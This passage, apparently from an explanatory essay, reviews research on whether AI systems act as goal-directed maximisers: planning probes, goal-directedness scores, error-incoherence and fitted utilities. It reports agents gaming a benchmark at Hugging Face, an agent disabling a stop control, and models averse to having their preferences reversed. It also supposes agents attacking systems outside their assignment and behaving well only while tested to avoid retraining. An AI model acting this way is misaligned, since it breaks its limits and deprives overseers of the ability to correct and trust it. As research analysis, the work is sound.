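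The evidence that this model makes long plans is weak. After the model had reasoned, a probe could identify its next move 66% of the time, but the best probe got the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Guessing randomly among four directions would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, but that is a low standard, because a probe using only the fact that the goal lay up and to the right would do much better.

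| Network | What researchers read from its activity | Did altering the activity change behaviour? | Competing options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero | Best move two turns ahead | Yes | Not shown |
| Sokoban network | Routes for the boxes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Last word of the next line | Yes | Yes, several rhymes |
| gpt-oss-20b | Rough map and the next few moves | Only with changes to every layer at once | Not shown |

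Reasoning models also search by comparing options in plain text, which can be seen without a probe. For example, a model may write down three possible causes of a bug, test one, and return to the list. The claim that systems search while they run is therefore true of many systems in use in 2026, though not of everything they do.

### How hard models try

A maximiser would put everything it has into its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this with the goals people give them. A weak model may fail while doing its best, so they compared each model with its own ability:

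goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its ability − random score)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to about 0.2 cm. The researchers first tested how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time.

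Suppose a model would build towers averaging 17 cm if it fully used its ability, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, so the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of its blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built using the measurements it had. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. In a different task, where random events disrupted the building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1, although neither did the task perfectly.

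These models did not maximise the goal in their instructions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained them to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing its instructions half-heartedly, or it might be pursuing brevity effectively. The study also excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, and the eight models it tested are now old. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, worked persistently for days towards a passing score.

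The maze experiments suggest another way a model can fall short of being a goal-directed optimiser. When a locked door blocked the path, gpt-oss-20b fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. It still reached the goal in nearly all these attempts, so it was pursuing the goal while also following an old association. Such a system would fall within Grace's range between a thermostat and a maximiser.

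### Whether errors on long tasks point anywhere

The finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* that errors become less consistent on longer tasks rests on one measure, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call it error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The formula has drawn criticism because it is a ratio. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 100%, but it rarely makes mistakes, so the figure doesn't show that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal competently. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. The post also objects that the paper more or less assumes that models don't deceive their testers.

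*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. The main experiment sorts questions by how long models think about them. Hard questions take longer, and a model that doesn't know the answer may give a different guess each time, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty by dividing the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts showed more incoherence, although the two groups had similar accuracy. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but a model may also reason for longer when an attempt is going wrong. Another of their results supports that explanation. When they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were itself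 the cause, error-incoherence should have risen.

In their most direct test of the maximiser idea, they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moves down a mathematical surface towards its lowest point, and the network learns to predict each step. When a network had to take many steps by itself, its path became less coherent as it went on. Larger networks got closer to the right point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

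Networks that learn by copying correct steps never practise recovering from their own mistakes, so it isn't surprising that their errors build up. Reinforcement learning scores whole attempts and can reward a system for recovering. The experiment shows that training a network to imitate an optimiser doesn't reliably make it one, but leaves open what reinforcement learning would produce.

Hägele and colleagues also argue from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Of all the rules by which a system could move from one state to the next, only a vanishingly small fraction optimise a fixed objective, so they think developers would need considerable effort to build a system that does. Rules that play good chess or write correct French are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces systems that follow them. The argument counts against maximisers that appear by chance, but companies are paying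 a great deal to train systems that get results.

### Preferences among outcomes

A system can act erratically and still have stable preferences among outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, with the options in both orders, because models don't always give the same answer.

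They then looked for utilities that would fit the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Probes could recover the utilities from the models' internal activity.

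Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which recalls Bostrom's point about agents protecting their final goals. But they were also more averse to gaining power by force, which would be surprising if they valued power as a means to their other goals.

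Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI models in a meaningful sense, but they mainly measured stated preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' stated preferences vary greatly with how the question is presented. Asking each question with the options in both orders averages out a bias toward one position, but can make that bias look like indifference. A model that always answers "A" will choose each option 50% of the time.

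The forced choice also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because a model with such a gap still has to pick an option. To find a gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then consistently chose it.

The test that came closest to measuring choices used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. This links the ranking to free answers, but the link is weak for a maximiser, and the choices were hypothetical. A model that ranks outcomes consistently when asked might never use that ranking while it repairs a database. The results show that models can score outcomes across the whole world, which Deep Blue could not do, but not that they choose their actions by those scores.

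### Agents that go beyond their limits

Tasks with boundaries provide evidence about how agents act. The attack on Hugging Face is one case, but a controlled test could show how often agents cross such boundaries.

In a hypothetical example, testers give an older and a newer model the same cybersecurity exercise in a simulation and tell both to attack only the systems on a list. The newer model completes an attack on an unlisted system in 30% of its runs, and the older one does so in 6%.

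This would make the newer model look much more willing to cross a line, but these invented figures count only completed attacks. If the older model tried as often and failed more, the difference would partly reflect skill. Everitt and colleagues faced the same problem with their blocks, and testers can solve it here in a similar way, by measuring how well each model carries out such an attack when asked to.

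Such a result would still be relevant to whether systems score outcomes beyond their tasks. An agent that attacks a system outside its assignment is at least treating the wider world as somewhere it can act. If it attacks because doing so helps with the assignment, it needs no goal of its own, much like the agent that disabled a stop control to finish moving a company's records.

On this reading, the models fail to follow limits, perhaps because training rewarded them for finishing difficult tasks but taught them much less reliably which methods were forbidden. Alternatively, a model may have a lasting goal and treat its assignment only as an opportunity to advance that goal. Either reading could explain a given rate of unrequested attacks, but the two lead to different predictions about further tests.

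| Change in the test | If the agent only neglects limits | If it has a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Testers cancel the task halfway | It stops | It may continue, or wait for another chance |
| Testers set an unrelated task | It crosses whichever limits obstruct the new task | It may cross limits that have nothing to do with the new task |
| Testers provide an easy, permitted route | It mostly takes that route | It may still go outside |

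The simpler explanation is that the agents neglect limits, which fits what METR found at Hugging Face, where the agents' misconduct centred on passing one benchmark. An agent with a lasting goal might also have reason to stay within its limits more carefully during testing, since repeated violations could lead developers to retrain or withhold it.

That last point also weakens the table as a test. An agent that recognised the experiment could stop when the testers cancelled its task and resume its project later, so good behaviour in all three cases would not rule out a lasting goal. Researchers would need to identify such a goal in the model's internal activity and show that altering it changes the model's behaviour. They have done this for a rhyme and for a route through a Sokoban level, but a goal that lasts from one task to the next is much harder to find.
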